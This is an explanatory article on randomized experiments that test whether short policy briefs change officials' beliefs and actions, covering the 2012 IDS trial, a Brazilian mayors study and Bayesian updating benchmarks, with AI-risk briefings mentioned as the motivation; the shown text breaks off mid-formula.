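# Do short policy briefs change officials' beliefs? The experimental evidence and what it implies for briefings on AI risk

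## What a policy brief is meant to do and how an experiment can test it

A policy brief is a short, non-technical document that summarizes evidence on one policy question for people who make or influence decisions. Think tanks, universities, charities and international agencies produce large numbers of briefs and send them to officials (elected politicians, civil servants and legislative staff). Groups worried about the risks of advanced AI use much the same format to make their case to lawmakers. A brief is meant to change what its readers believe and, later, what they do. Over the past two decades, researchers have used randomized experiments to test whether briefs have these effects. Nearly all of these experiments concern other subjects, such as health, education and foreign aid, so their implications for AI have to be inferred.

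### Briefs, one-pagers and evidence summaries

*What Difference does a Policy Brief Make?* (Beynon, Chapoy and colleagues, 2012) defines a brief much as above and adds that a reader should need no other document to follow it. There is little agreement beyond that, including on length. *Guidelines and recommendations for preparing policy briefs from research into policy-making* (Derstroff, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) collects 67 guides to writing briefs. Of the 52 that give a length, 25 recommend two to eight pages, a few recommend less than two, and others allow more than eight.

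A one-pager is a brief cut down to a single page. It may be all the official gets, or it may be the first page of a longer document, as in the 1:3:25 format that Derstroff and colleagues describe, which has one page of take-home messages, a three-page summary and a 25-page report. An evidence summary condenses a systematic review, which is a study that gathers and appraises the existing research on a question by a stated method. Petkovic, Welch and colleagues (2018), in *Do evidence summaries increase health policy‐makers' use of evidence from systematic reviews?*, note that an evidence summary usually covers a single review, whereas a policy brief may draw on several and add local context or costs. In practice, organizations use these labels loosely. Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Components and methodology of evidence briefs for policy*, found eight different names for such documents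 among 22 organizations, half of which used "policy brief".

The usual argument for briefs is that policymakers have little time to read. A researcher writing for the World Bank says they cannot read a full academic paper, let alone several, and that almost every proposal for an impact evaluation promises a short policy note. On Think Tanks' *Should think tanks write policy briefs?* (2012) reports that 80% of think tanks in a survey across Latin America, Africa and Asia produced some kind of brief. It adds that contracts with funders tend to list briefs as deliverables, which makes them an end in themselves.

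It is less clear whether officials value briefs. Research to Action's *Top tips for writing impactful policy briefs* (2022) summarizes a literature review by Diana Arnautu and Christian Dagenais, who found that policymakers consider briefs useful, often as a starting point for discussion. Beynon and colleagues cite two surveys with conflicting results. In one, 79% of respondents called briefs valuable, though critics thought some of the questions were leading. In the other, conducted across three continents, briefs came out among the least useful sources of information. In any case, these surveys measure whether people like briefs, and an official can like a brief and still ignore it. There is also little evidence behind the advice on how to write briefs, since Derstroff and colleagues found that very few of the guides show signs of systematic testing.

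### The chain from receipt to action

The case for sending a brief assumes that it will reach an official, who will read it, understand it, believe it and act on it. Beynon and colleagues described a version of this chain of events for their randomized trial of a policy brief, published in 2012, and acknowledged that it was overly simple.

A brief can fail at any stage, from being read to being acted on. Busy people discard much of what they receive after a glance at the title, source or layout. Those who read on may interpret the findings to suit what they already think, or remember only the parts that agree with them. Beynon and colleagues cite a 1979 experiment in which 48 students with firm views for or against the death penalty read two supposed studies of whether it deters crime, one finding that it does and one finding that it does not. Each side found the study that supported its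 view more convincing, and the two sides' attitudes moved further apart. An official who accepts a brief's conclusion may still lack the authority, money or opportunity to act on it.

Readers can also skip steps. An official may forward a brief without opening it, or after reading and rejecting it. Someone who has misunderstood the message may act on the misunderstanding, and someone who disbelieves it may commission new research to prove it wrong. Beynon, Gaarder and colleagues (2012) observe in *Passing on the Hot Potato* that some of these responses could subvert the brief's purpose. So frequent forwarding is poor evidence that a brief has changed anyone's mind.

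On Think Tanks argues that nobody expects a brief to work alone, which would make the whole chain a straw man. It recommends informal meetings, with the brief as a reminder of what was discussed. Mohan and White (2025), in *Enhancing Policy Impact Through Knowledge Translation*, likewise regard traditional dissemination, including briefs, as insufficient for policy to take up research. Beynon and colleagues accept much of this but reply that most organizations release their briefs as standalone documents that anyone may read. That seems a good enough reason to test the document by itself, as long as we don't judge a campaign that also includes meetings by a weak result for the brief alone.

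### Five outcomes

Much confusion about whether briefs "work" comes from running together results of different kinds. Take a brief about a programme that is meant to raise school enrolment. It might have any of these effects on an education official:

| Outcome | Example | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | The official opens the brief and reads it | Email opens, clicks, questions about the content |
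| Opinion formation | An official who had no view of the programme now has one | The share of people who answer "don't know" |
| Updating | An official who expected a large gain now expects a smaller one | Estimates or ratings before and after reading |
| Intention | The official plans to raise the matter with colleagues | A question about plans |
| Action | The official raises it, or changes the budget | Votes, budgets, replies to letters or, failing those, the official's own account |

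A person's prior is what they believed before seeing the evidence, including how sure they were. Updating is the change from the prior to the belief they hold afterwards. It differs from opinion formation, in which someone who answered "don't know" comes to hold a view, but the two are easy to confuse because both shift the average answer to a survey.

Masset, Gardeer and colleagues (2013), in *What is the Impact of a Policy Brief?*, describe reading, understanding and changing one's beliefs as only the first step between research and policy. Even that may be too orderly, because officials can act without changing their beliefs, for example by citing a brief in a speech to confirm a policy already in place. Petkovic and colleagues call this symbolic use of research, and distinguish it from instrumental use, where research directly informs a decision, and conceptual use, where it improves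 someone's understanding of a problem. Different measures of research use can also give conflicting results. In a Canadian trial that Petkovic and colleagues reviewed, tailored messages had no significant effect on how far staff in public health departments reported using research, yet the number of evidence-based policies and programmes in those departments increased.

### What random assignment and a placebo add

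Suppose officials who read the enrolment brief are more sceptical of the programme than officials who did not. The brief may have persuaded them, or officials who were already sceptical may have been more likely to read it. Comparing the same officials' views before and after reading doesn't isolate the brief's effect either, because a newspaper story or a budget crisis may have changed their views in the meantime.

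Random assignment deals with both problems. If a computer randomly chooses who gets the brief, the two groups differ at the start only by chance, and both are exposed to the same outside events. If a later difference between them is too large to be due to chance, it is the effect of sending the brief.

Beynon and colleagues gave their control group a placebo brief rather than nothing. It had a similar format to the real brief but covered another subject, progress towards the United Nations' development goals. They did this because people who know that researchers are studying them may behave differently (the Hawthorne effect), and a questionnaire can by itself make people think harder about a subject or about their own influence. With the placebo, everyone was in a study, received a brief and answered the same questions. As a further check, the questionnaires covered some policies that the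 real brief never mentioned, such as cash transfers. If opinions on those had shifted too, the survey itself would have been a likely cause.

A placebo also helps when researchers must rely on people's own reports of what they did. If readers exaggerate, the placebo group should exaggerate about as much as the group given the real brief, so the exaggeration should cancel out when the groups are compared. This works only if the real brief gives people no extra reason to exaggerate, which is hard to verify.

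Some trials, including several of the six that Petkovic and colleagues reviewed, only compare versions of a summary with one another. Because they have neither a placebo group nor a group that receives nothing, they can show that one version works better than another, but not that either works better than sending nothing.

### Survey experiments and field experiments

A survey experiment randomly varies what respondents read inside a questionnaire and compares their answers. Researchers have almost no other way to study how opinions form and change, since beliefs leave no public record. But respondents have already agreed to pay attention, and a brief may fail to get that attention in ordinary life. Respondents also face no consequences for their answers. Asking about intentions adds another risk, which Beynon and colleagues acknowledge in their own design. Someone who has declared a plan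 may become more likely to carry it out, or to claim that they did.

A field experiment randomly varies what officials receive in their ordinary work and observes what they do. It can measure attention and action under realistic conditions, but it usually reveals little about the steps in between. If officials don't act, the researcher may not know whether they never opened the brief, read it and disagreed, or agreed but had no power to act. Officials who never read the brief also shrink the measured effect. Suppose one official in ten opens an email, and reading it raises the chance of acting by 20 percentage points, say from 10% to 30%. The difference between the group that was sent the email and the group that was not is then only 2 percentage points. That figure is useful to a campaigner deciding whether to send the email, but it understates how persuasive the text is to those who read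 it.

### How far a belief should move

When a survey experiment finds that officials barely changed their minds, it is tempting to conclude that they are stubborn. Whether that is fair depends on how far they ought to have moved, and for numerical beliefs there is a standard benchmark. A rational reader takes a weighted average of the prior and the new evidence, and weights each by its precision, which is one divided by its variance:

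$$\text{new estimate} = \frac{\dfrac{m}{\sigma^2} + \dfrac{x}{s^2}}{\dfrac{1}{\sigma^2} + \dfrac{1}{s^2}}$$

Here $m$ is what the official expected, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that expectation (how unsure the official was), $x$ is the study's result and $s$ is its standard error (how imprecise the study was).

A hypothetical official expects the programme to raise enrolment by 10 points, with a standard deviation of 4. A study finds a gain of 2 points. If its standard error is also 4, the prior and the study deserve equal weight, and the new estimate is 6. If its standard error is 2, the study's variance is 4 against the prior's 16, so the study gets four times the weight and the new estimate is 3.6. If the official is much surer at the outset, with a standard deviation of 1, the less precise study lowers the estimate only to about 9.5. An official can therefore be right to move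 by only about half a point after a study that found a fifth of the expected gain.

By the same arithmetic, someone who has no idea what the programme does has, in effect, a prior with a very large variance, and should more or less adopt the study's figure. Briefs should therefore affect people who start at "don't know" more than people with settled views, even if every reader is perfectly reasonable, so that pattern alone doesn't prove bias. To show bias, researchers have to measure how sure people were beforehand, or find people moving away from the study's result, since under this rule the new estimate always lies between the prior and that result.

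The rule assumes that the study is unbiased, that the official hasn't already taken it into account, and that its result applies to the official's own schools. An official who doubts that the result applies there should treat the study as less precise than its standard error suggests. Many briefs make the weighting harder by leaving out how good the evidence is. Of the 50 briefs that Song and colleagues examined, most of them on health, only 10 described how certain the evidence was.

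### Small effects and scarce officials

If the right response to a brief is often small, an experiment needs many participants to detect it. A study's statistical power is the probability that it will find an effect that really exists. Its minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect it can find with adequate power, conventionally 80%. Beynon and colleagues calculated that an experiment could detect a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations with two groups of 200 people, and about 0.4 with two groups of 100. They estimated that the latter difference equalled between 0.4 and 0.7 points on a belief scale from 0 to 5. If a brief truly moved people by only 0.2 points, a study with 100 people in each group would usually miss it, so a finding of "no significant effect" would not rule out an effect of that size.

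To halve the minimum detectable effect, a researcher needs four times as many participants. In the earlier email example, if 10% of officials would have acted anyway, detecting the 2-point gap would take roughly 3,800 officials in each group. The United States Congress has only 535 voting members. Experimenters can instead study local politicians, civil servants or legislative staff, who are more numerous, or readers who are not officials at all, but they then have to argue that the results carry over.

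Officials are also busy, and the ones who respond are unusual. In the 2012 trial, whose participants were mostly not officials, about 1% of the 75,000 people invited took part, and the World Bank post suggests that they may have had a strong interest in the topic or time to spare. Petkovic and colleagues reviewed an American trial with state legislators, their staff and administrators, which had a response rate of 35%. Random assignment keeps the comparison fair among those who take part, but it doesn't make them typical of officials. The resulting bias could run in either direction. Beynon and colleagues suggest that people with strong opinions may be keener to join, in which case a trial will understate a brief's effect on everyone else. Volunteers may also be unusually fond of research, which would lead the trial to overstate the effect.

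## The first randomized trial of a policy brief

Beynon and colleagues believed their trial was the first of its kind. They worked at the Institute of Development Studies (IDS), a British research institute; Norad, the Norwegian government's aid agency; and 3ie, a non-profit that promotes the use of evidence in development. 3ie paid £28,500 for the study. Most of their readers were aid workers and academics, not officials, so the trial is better evidence of how interested professionals respond to a brief than of how governments do.

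### Four groups and one review

The brief summarized a systematic review of farming programmes meant to improve the nutrition of children in developing countries. The two types of programme that matter most for the results are bio-fortification, which means breeding crops that contain more vitamins or minerals, and home gardens, where families grow their own food. The reviewers found that farming programmes led people to grow and eat more of the promoted foods. They found little or no effect on children's nutritional status, but warned that the available studies may have been too small to detect one.

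A reader who understood all this should have become more cautious. Beynon and colleagues themselves would have rated the evidence as weak for bio-fortification and average for home gardens, and would have said that each programme "sometimes" works.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. The first received only the three-page brief. The second received the brief and an opinion piece signed by Lawrence Haddad, the director of IDS and a co-author of the review. The third received the same brief and opinion piece, but the byline attributed the piece to an unnamed IDS research fellow. The control group received the placebo brief on the United Nations' development goals. Any difference between the second and third groups would be a messenger effect, meaning a difference caused by who is said to have sent or endorsed the same message.

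Before and after reading, everyone rated how strong the evidence was for each programme, from 1 (weak) to 4 (very strong), and whether the programme worked, from 1 (no) to 3 (yes). They could also answer "don't know".

### Who joined and who stayed

The team invited 75,000 people, most of whom had signed up for newsletters about development research. It gave them a week to respond and offered a chance of winning £100 for each follow-up survey they completed. Of the 807 who joined, 60% had a master's degree and another 20% a doctorate. About 60% worked for international aid organizations or NGOs and 20% in academia. Three-quarters dealt with agriculture or nutrition in their work.

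Half of them had gone by the first follow-up, and fewer than a third stayed to the end:

| Group | Joined | Straight after reading | One week | Three months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo brief | 202 | 104 | 61 | 59 |
| Brief alone | 203 | 106 | 67 | 55 |
| Brief and Haddad's opinion piece | 201 | 99 | 63 | 55 |
| Brief and unnamed fellow's opinion piece | 201 | 103 | 71 | 64 |
| All | 807 | 412 | 262 | 233 |

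The study ran over the northern summer, and spam filters stopped some of the emails. The team interviewed ten people who had answered the first follow-up but not the second. Most had missed the invitation, mistaken it for a survey they had already completed, or run out of time. These interviews can't explain why more people dropped out before the first follow-up, because everyone interviewed had answered it.

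Beynon and colleagues argue that attrition should not have distorted the comparison much, because all four groups shrank at about the same rate and the people who left had started with much the same beliefs as those who stayed. This is partly reassuring, but groups that shrink at the same rate can still lose different people. In the team's analysis, academics were more likely than others to leave the group that received the brief alone, and less likely to leave the group with the unnamed fellow's opinion piece. If academics respond differently to evidence, the groups were no longer quite comparable by the first follow-up.

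### More readers had an opinion

The brief's clearest effect was on whether people formed an opinion at all. Relative to the change among placebo readers, it raised the share of recipients with a view on the strength of the evidence by 27 percentage points for bio-fortification, 20 for small fisheries, 17 for home gardens and 11 for dairy farming. The dairy result is the weakest of the four and is significant only at the 10% level. The share with a view on whether the programmes work showed a clear gain only for bio-fortification, of 22 points.

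Placebo readers also became more likely to have a view on whether home gardens and dairy programmes work, by 10 and 12 points, although their brief covered neither. Without a placebo group, the team would have credited the brief being tested with these gains too. On cash transfers, breastfeeding and de-worming, which the questionnaire covered but the brief being tested did not, the groups changed by similar amounts.

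The new opinions were also fairly accurate. People who formed a view of the evidence on home gardens gave it a mean rating of 2.0, or "average", which is the rating the review supports. For bio-fortification the mean was 1.9, higher than the team's own rating of "weak" but well below the 2.7 that people with existing opinions had given at the start.

### Whether anyone changed their mind

People who already had a view changed their views less. Among them, the average rating of the evidence fell from 2.7 to 2.4 for bio-fortification and from 2.9 to 2.6 for home gardens. Their ratings of whether the programmes work fell by only about 0.1.

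In their 2012 report, Beynon and colleagues called the overall effect on beliefs "fairly weak" and said that readers with prior views had shifted slightly. The same four researchers, publishing as Masset and colleagues, wrote in a 2013 journal article that they had found "no evidence of a change in prior beliefs".

These statements can be reconciled because the falls of 0.3 are simple before-and-after differences, from which the team had not subtracted any change among placebo readers. An appendix to the 2012 report comes closer to a proper test, because it follows only people who answered all four surveys. Their ratings of the evidence on home gardens dropped by 0.38 between the first survey and the second, but the ratings of those who read the brief fell by an estimated 0.04 less than those of placebo readers. For bio-fortification, the ratings of the brief's readers fell by an extra 0.14,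 which was not statistically significant. So people with opinions did become more cautious, but the team couldn't show that the brief was the reason.

The article's wording is therefore safer, though it does not mean that the brief had no effect on settled opinions. The appendix analysis uses only 61 observations for bio-fortification and 92 for home gardens, and the team drew no conclusions from it. The larger sample from the first follow-up is not much better. About half of those 412 people had started with a view of the evidence on bio-fortification, which leaves roughly 50 in the placebo group and 150 in the other three groups combined. A comparison of that size can reliably detect only a difference of at least about 0.45 standard deviations. If ratings had a standard deviation of around one point, the trial would usually have missed a true fall of 0.3 points.

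Two tables in the 2012 report also seem to conflict. One pools the three versions of the brief and gives a rise of 0.27 in ratings of the bio-fortification evidence, which is far from significant (p = 0.965). The other separates the versions and gives falls of 0.44, 0.67 and 0.46. The fall of 0.67, for the version with Haddad's opinion piece, is clearly significant, and the other two are borderline.

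Three falls can't average out to a rise, so the pooled table almost certainly contains misprints. Its 0.27 also appears higher up for the share of people with an opinion. Combined with that p-value, it would imply a standard error of about six points on a 1-to-4 scale. The table's home-garden figures for strength of evidence and for effectiveness are also identical, down to the p-values. It makes more sense to trust the separate figures, which show a fall of about half a point.

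But even that fall doesn't come entirely from readers changing their minds, because the average covers everyone who had an opinion at the time, including people who had just formed one. Suppose that 50 readers start with opinions that average 2.7, and another 25 then form opinions that average 1.9. The average drops to about 2.4 even if none of the first 50 change theirs. The World Bank post on the trial likewise attributes the lower ratings to readers who had no opinion beforehand. It adds that readers in two of the groups lowered their view of whether bio-fortification works, but neither of those falls is statistically significant in the 2012 report.

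### Stubborn readers or sensible ones

In an early account of the results, On Think Tanks attributed the lack of change to confirmation bias. It suggested that readers who already had an opinion kept it, perhaps especially when the brief contradicted them. Beynon and colleagues tested one version of this idea. If people were defending their beliefs, those most convinced by the programmes should have rated the brief as less persuasive. Instead, readers who had initially called the evidence on home gardens "very strong" found the brief's argument more convincing than other readers did, and thought its evidence stronger.

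The team thinks people admired research that challenged their beliefs but kept those beliefs anyway. They may also not have noticed the challenge. Enthusiasts for home gardens may simply have been pleased to receive a brief on the subject.

It was also right for readers to change their views only a little on whether the programme works. The review's result on nutrition was imprecise, so it gave someone with long experience of a programme little reason to abandon their view. A reader who still called the evidence strong is harder to excuse, because the review had examined the state of the evidence directly. The ratings fit this distinction, as those for the strength of the evidence fell more after reading than those for effectiveness.

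### What readers thought the message was

In the first follow-up, the team asked people to state the brief's key message in their own words, and a coder later classified 90 of the answers. The most common theme, in 28 of them, was that policymakers should insist on proper evaluation before funding such programmes, which was one of the brief's points. Another 26 were general statements about child malnutrition. Only eight conveyed that bio-fortification might help but was still unproven, and eight others got the message about bio-fortification wrong. According to the World Bank post, bio-fortification was the only programme the brief singled out in the policy implications on its first page.

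Some answers only repeated the brief's opening line, which made the team doubt that those respondents had read the brief. The exact counts are less reliable than the overall pattern, because one person did all the coding and the brief contained several overlapping messages.

After the last survey, the team interviewed another 24 people, chosen because their answers looked interesting. Five had kept an inflated view of bio-fortification or home gardens throughout. Two worked in other fields and remembered little of the brief. Two more remembered it better but didn't realize that its conclusions were more cautious than their own. Only the fifth recognized that his view differed from the brief's, and he said that his opinion came from experience and that the brief had shown a lack of data without proving him wrong.

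Five other interviewees had changed an existing opinion, and only two of them gave the brief any credit. One of those two had become less accurate and now overrated both programmes. The other three mentioned sources such as a BBC radio programme and focus groups with farmers.

The interviews also cast some doubt on the survey answers, because one of the men whose ratings had stayed too high had evidently learned something that the ratings didn't capture. He told the interviewer that the brief had taught him that bio-fortification was "not as proven as it seems". He had then searched for the underlying papers, and was surprised that the Indian government was going ahead with a pilot.

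### What readers planned and what they did

The team asked about 11 possible responses. The easiest were re-reading the brief, sending it to someone and telling someone about it. Readers could also write a blog post or article, read the full study, look for more information on the studies in the brief, or look for other research on the topic. The most demanding were reviewing their policies or practice, reviewing their approach to research, changing their policies or practice, and commissioning new research.

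People mostly planned and reported easy actions. Of 141 people who had planned to tell someone about the message, 84 said a week later that they had. Only 26 had planned to change their policies or practice, and nine of them said they had.

The brief looks less effective when compared with the placebo. After one week, the average score for having changed policy or practice was 1.26 among people who had received the brief and 1.27 among placebo readers, on a scale where 1 means "no", 2 means "no, but I intend to" and 3 means "yes". The only significant difference on any of the 11 responses was that placebo readers were more likely to have looked for other research on the topic.

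Beynon and colleagues report that the brief's readers were significantly more likely than placebo readers to intend to tell someone about it, send it on and re-read it. Their test statistics for these differences, 4.7, 3.2 and 3.0, look too large. The averages and standard deviations printed beside them, with about 104 placebo readers and 308 readers of the brief, give roughly 2.1, 1.6 and 1.3. The usual threshold for significance is about 2, so only the difference in intention to tell someone would be significant, and only barely.

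The placebo brief was a neutral control for beliefs about farming programmes, which it didn't discuss, but not for actions. The team asked placebo readers whether they had changed their practice on "the topic of the policy brief", which for them was the development goals. These readers also rated their brief as more relevant to their work than the other groups rated theirs. So for actions the trial compared two real briefs with each other, and the near-identical scores for policy change don't show that the briefs had no effect.

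In the interviews, a few readers described acting on the brief, though not always in line with its cautious message. A lecturer in Malaysia revised her recommendations on food security to treat bio-fortification as a short-term measure that needed to be combined with something else. A Nigerian researcher adapted the forms that the agriculture ministry used to evaluate its programmes. The brief described bio-fortification as unproven, but the head of an NGO in Malawi used the brief to help develop a new way of giving children bio-fortified food, and a member of another local NGO said that bio-fortification might become a major theme of the organization's work. Another reader forwarded the brief to 22 colleagues, partly because it was a good example of how to write one.

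None of the people who had acted needed anyone else's approval. Three interviewees who had wanted larger changes in their organizations said bureaucracy, entrenched attitudes and fixed programme cycles had stopped them.

Women were less likely than men to find the brief convincing or to plan to act on it, and people who felt they had influence over local government were more likely to act. *What makes a policy brief stick?* (Chapoy, 2012) recommends aiming briefs at such "movers and shakers". But the trial didn't randomize gender or perceived influence, and people who think they are influential may just be more active in general.

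### The name on the opinion piece

None of the three versions changed beliefs significantly more than the others, so Haddad's name had no detectable effect on beliefs. The team argues, however, that his name did encourage people to share the brief.

The report's detailed tables contain another error. In the three tables that break down plans and actions by group, the column headings don't match the text. As printed, they show Haddad's opinion piece making people more likely to write a blog post and, after a week, to change their policies. A later table lists the same 11 responses in a different order, and with that order the numbers fit the text. They also fit the spread of the answers. Hardly anyone wrote a blog post, for instance, so that column should have one of the smallest standard errors, and under the later order it does. Under that order, the apparent effect on policy is an effect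 on readers reviewing their approach to research.

With the headings corrected, the differences from the placebo group in sharing, again on a three-point scale, were:

| Response | Brief alone | Haddad's opinion piece | Unnamed fellow's opinion piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned to send it on | 0.08 | 0.37 | 0.15 |
| Had sent it on after one week | −0.12 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Had sent it on after three months | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.28 |
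| Planned to tell someone | 0.11 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| Had told someone after one week | −0.01 | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| Had told someone after three months | −0.01 | 0.66 | 0.33 |

Haddad's version always does best, followed by the unnamed fellow's and then the brief alone. This looks more like an effect of adding an opinion piece than of Haddad's name, though the name may add a little. Beynon and colleagues infer an effect of authority because Haddad's version differs significantly from the placebo on sending the brief, while the unnamed fellow's does not. But testing for that effect requires comparing the two versions with each other, and by a rough calculation from the printed standard errors, none of the six gaps between them is significant.

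Haddad's name probably didn't have much effect. Only about a fifth of participants said at the start that they knew him, although his title could have impressed others. Of seven interviewees who had received his piece, three had never heard of him, and two of those couldn't remember the piece. Two of the four who knew him said this had affected how they read the brief.

Accounts of this result also changed over time. In March 2012, On Think Tanks covered a seminar by the team and reported that Haddad's name had no significant effect on opinions or sharing. By August, the published report described a "clear" effect on readers' intentions to share. Fisher (2012), in *Can a policy brief be an effective tool for policy influence?*, passed on the team's advice to include an opinion piece and a recognized author, and Chapoy concluded that "messengers matter". In *Passing on the Hot Potato*, Beynon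 and colleagues suggest that readers may feel closer to an author whose personality comes through. That may be true, but this trial is weak evidence for it, and later experiments that vary only the source test it better.

Even if a well-known name does lead readers to share a brief more widely, its findings may not spread more accurately. Chapoy notes that some readers shared the message because of the title, the subject or the author's name.

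### How far to trust the results

In each survey, the team compared three versions of the brief with the placebo on 11 responses, making 33 comparisons. If the briefs made no difference, one or two of these would be significant at the 5% level by chance, and about three at the 10% level, which the team also marks. In the tables by group, three comparisons in each survey were significant at the 5% level. In all three from the one-week survey, readers of the brief had looked for *less* further information than placebo readers.

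The strongest sharing result, on plans to tell someone about Haddad's version, has a p-value of about 0.002, above the 0.0015 that a strict correction for 33 comparisons would require. That correction is harsh when the outcomes overlap as much as these do, and the result gains some support because sharing stands out in more than one survey. But the later surveys are not independent confirmation, because they questioned a shrinking set of the same people. The gains in opinion formation are better supported. For bio-fortification and home gardens, the p-values on having a view of the evidence are below 0.001.

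Beynon and colleagues are open about most of the trial's limits. They accept that their volunteers don't represent the general population, and suspect that they don't represent the mailing lists either. The trial relied on what people said they had done, but Beynon and colleagues see no particular reason for exaggeration. They note that people claimed fewer of the demanding actions, and that the interviews revealed some under-reporting and no boasting. They had also included a fictitious expert, Antony Sturman, in the first questionnaire. Between 3% and 6% of each group claimed to know of him, so a few people do overclaim, but men and women did so about equally. None of this can establish whether a policy changed, which would require observing decisions, as some later field experiments did.

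On Think Tanks also published the objection that communications staff already knew the trial's lessons, including that people listen more to well-known and respected figures. The trial was worth running on that point because a respected name made no measurable difference to readers' beliefs.

The trial's most important limit for other subjects is that, as Beynon and colleagues acknowledge, the brief's message was inconclusive and gave readers little to act on beyond a call for more research. They suggest that a brief with firmer findings and clear recommendations might have done better, but point out that systematic reviews often end inconclusively. Because all three versions of the brief summarized the same review, the trial cannot separate the effect of a weak format from that of a weak message.

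## Survey experiments that measure how officials update

Readers in the 2012 trial rated evidence on a four-point scale, and there is no way to calculate how far such a rating should move. That calculation requires readers to state a belief as a number before and after reading a study that reports its result in the same units. Several teams have since run survey experiments that come closer to this, with officials as some or all of the participants. Most of these officials responded to evidence, but it is harder to say whether they responded by the right amount.

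### How far officials move

The most detailed evidence on elected officials comes from Brazil, where mayors run preschools and have wide control over municipal spending. For *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues worked with the National Confederation of Municipalities, a nonpartisan body that includes more than 80% of Brazil's 5,570 municipalities. Research assistants approached people between sessions at 14 of its conferences in 2017 and 2018 and recruited 764 officials from 579 municipalities, including 38% of the mayors who attended. About half of the participants were mayors, and the rest were local legislators, vice-mayors and municipal secretaries, who run the bureaucracy under the mayor.

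The subject was early childhood programmes that aim to improve children's cognitive skills. Researchers usually express such gains in standard deviations of test scores, so the team told officials, for comparison, that an extra year of high school in Brazil is associated with a gain of 0.2 standard deviations. Each official then privately entered on a tablet the gain they would expect from such a programme in their own municipality. The average guess was 0.42, and the guesses varied a good deal, with a standard deviation of 0.22.

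The team then offered each official the result of one of four real randomized trials, chosen at random. At this point officials knew only the trial's location and sample size. To measure how much they wanted the result, the team gave each of them 100 lottery tickets for a trip to the United States and asked how many they would give up to see it. A computer then drew a number. Officials who had bid at least that many tickets gave up the number drawn and saw the result, and the others kept all their tickets. Because the bid determined whether officials saw the result but not how many tickets they gave up for it, they had nothing to gain by bidding more or less than the result was worth to them.

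On average, officials bid 45 tickets, which the team estimated were worth about $36, based on a similar exercise with gift cards. 99% of officials bid something. The tickets were their own, however, so the bids don't show that a mayor would spend municipal money on research. Hjort and colleagues concede that some bids may reflect confusion or a wish to please the researchers. These problems matter less for the results on updating, because 80% to 90% of participants saw the result whatever they had bid.

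Officials' expectations for their own municipality moved as follows after the first result:

| Trial | Sample size | Average belief after seeing the result | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 123 | 0.49 | +0.075 |
| Jamaica | 130 | 0.51 | +0.096 |
| Colombia | 1,420 | 0.37 | −0.034 |
| United States, several states | 4,667 | 0.35 | −0.073 |

The team didn't ask people who had seen no result for a second estimate, and being asked twice can shift answers by itself, as the placebo readers in the 2012 trial showed. But each official saw the result of a randomly chosen trial, so repeated questioning can't explain why those who saw the Jamaican result ended up 0.16 higher than those who saw the result from several American states. That gap is nearly as large as the gain the team had associated with an extra year of high school.

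Across both rounds of the experiment, officials on average put about two-thirds of the weight on their prior belief and one-third on the study when forming a new belief. The weight on the study fell from 0.37 in the first round to 0.26 in the second, when officials saw another trial. The updating benchmark predicts a fall, because the first trial should already have made officials more certain.

The right weight to give the study depends on how sure officials were at the start. One-third would be right for someone who considers their prior twice as precise as the study. The team asked only for a single best guess, so it could not measure certainty, and it declines to say whether officials moved too little or too much on average.

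Officials also varied widely around the average. Across both rounds, 43% moved part of the way towards the results, 28% didn't move, 15% moved away and 13% overshot. Some of this variation is an artefact of the tablet, which accepted answers only in steps of 0.1, so an official whose belief rose from 0.46 to 0.54 would have entered 0.5 both times. Moving away can also be reasonable. Someone who thinks American programmes are unusually well run might treat an American result slightly above their own guess as bad news for Brazil. The 28% who didn't move were not necessarily stubborn either, though it is odd that they would consider the information worthless when nearly all officials had bid for it.

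Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, measured both what people expected and how certain they were, by asking them to spread probability over a range of possible effects. But their sample was less suitable. They recruited 400 people through workshops on impact evaluation run by the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank, by video call, and at the two banks' headquarters. Only 21% were what they call policymakers, meaning programme officers, evaluation specialists and mid-level ministry staff. Another 40% worked for aid agencies, and 39% were researchers.

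The policymakers expected larger effects than the researchers did and were more confident in their estimates, although they reported knowing less about the programmes. An official whose prior is overconfident will change their beliefs too little even if they follow the updating rule perfectly, so a small change does not by itself show that they updated incorrectly. A brief that only reports a result does not correct the overconfidence.

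Vivalt and Coville asked participants to imagine a programme of school meals, or of cash payments to families, in a place where 90% of children were already enrolled in school. Participants stated how much they expected enrolment to rise, then saw two invented study results, described as replications of work on the same programme. They therefore had little reason to doubt that the results applied, so the benchmark can be used to calculate how much they should have updated.

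By that standard, the typical participant updated too much, treating the studies as more precise than they were. Vivalt and Coville simulated such a person reading six studies, a typical number for a topic in development economics. The person would expect a gain of 4.5 percentage points, while an ideal reader with the same prior would expect 4.1. Their 95% interval would be 2.2 points wide, when it should be 3.2. These figures depend on the model and on the starting beliefs, and individual answers were erratic, with only 55% of participants' weights on the new data between 0 and 1. Still, overreacting to evidence is the opposite of what officials are usually accused of, which is ignoring it.

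### Whether they notice how precise the evidence is

Officials in Brazil valued larger studies more. They bid about 9% more to see them, and their beliefs moved about 46% of the way to a large study's result, compared with 33% for a small one. In a follow-up survey, 59% of those who preferred large studies gave statistical precision as a reason. Another 23% thought large studies were more likely to have tested a programme at scale.

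The two larger trials had also found smaller effects, so officials may have given them more weight because modest results seemed more believable. The team could partly check this because, at six of the 14 conferences, it had reported longer-term and therefore smaller effects for the small trials. The extra weight officials gave to large trials did not differ significantly at those six conferences.

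Hjort and colleagues compared this sensitivity with the benchmark. If $w$ is the weight a reader puts on a study and $n$ is its sample size, then for two studies $j$ and $k$, an ideal reader's weights should satisfy

$$\frac{w_j/(1-w_j)}{w_k/(1-w_k)} = \frac{n_j}{n_k}$$

The Colombian trial was 10.9 times as large as the Jamaican one, so by this formula officials should have given it 10.9 times as much weight relative to their prior beliefs. They gave it only 1.8 times as much. For the large American trial and the one in Michigan, the ratio should have been 37.9 and was 5.4. If an official gives the Jamaican trial a weight of one-third, for example, the formula implies a weight of about 85% for the Colombian trial, while a ratio of 1.8 implies only 47%.

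Hjort and colleagues describe this as an underreaction, but the formula assumes that sample size is the only reason to doubt a study. The officials were predicting effects in their own municipalities, and a larger sample in Colombia doesn't make Colombia more like Brazil. Suppose that an official expects the true effects in two places to differ by a typical amount $t$ (a standard deviation), and that the studies have standard errors $s_j$ and $s_k$. The right ratio is then

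$$\frac{s_k^2+t^2}{s_j^2+t^2}$$

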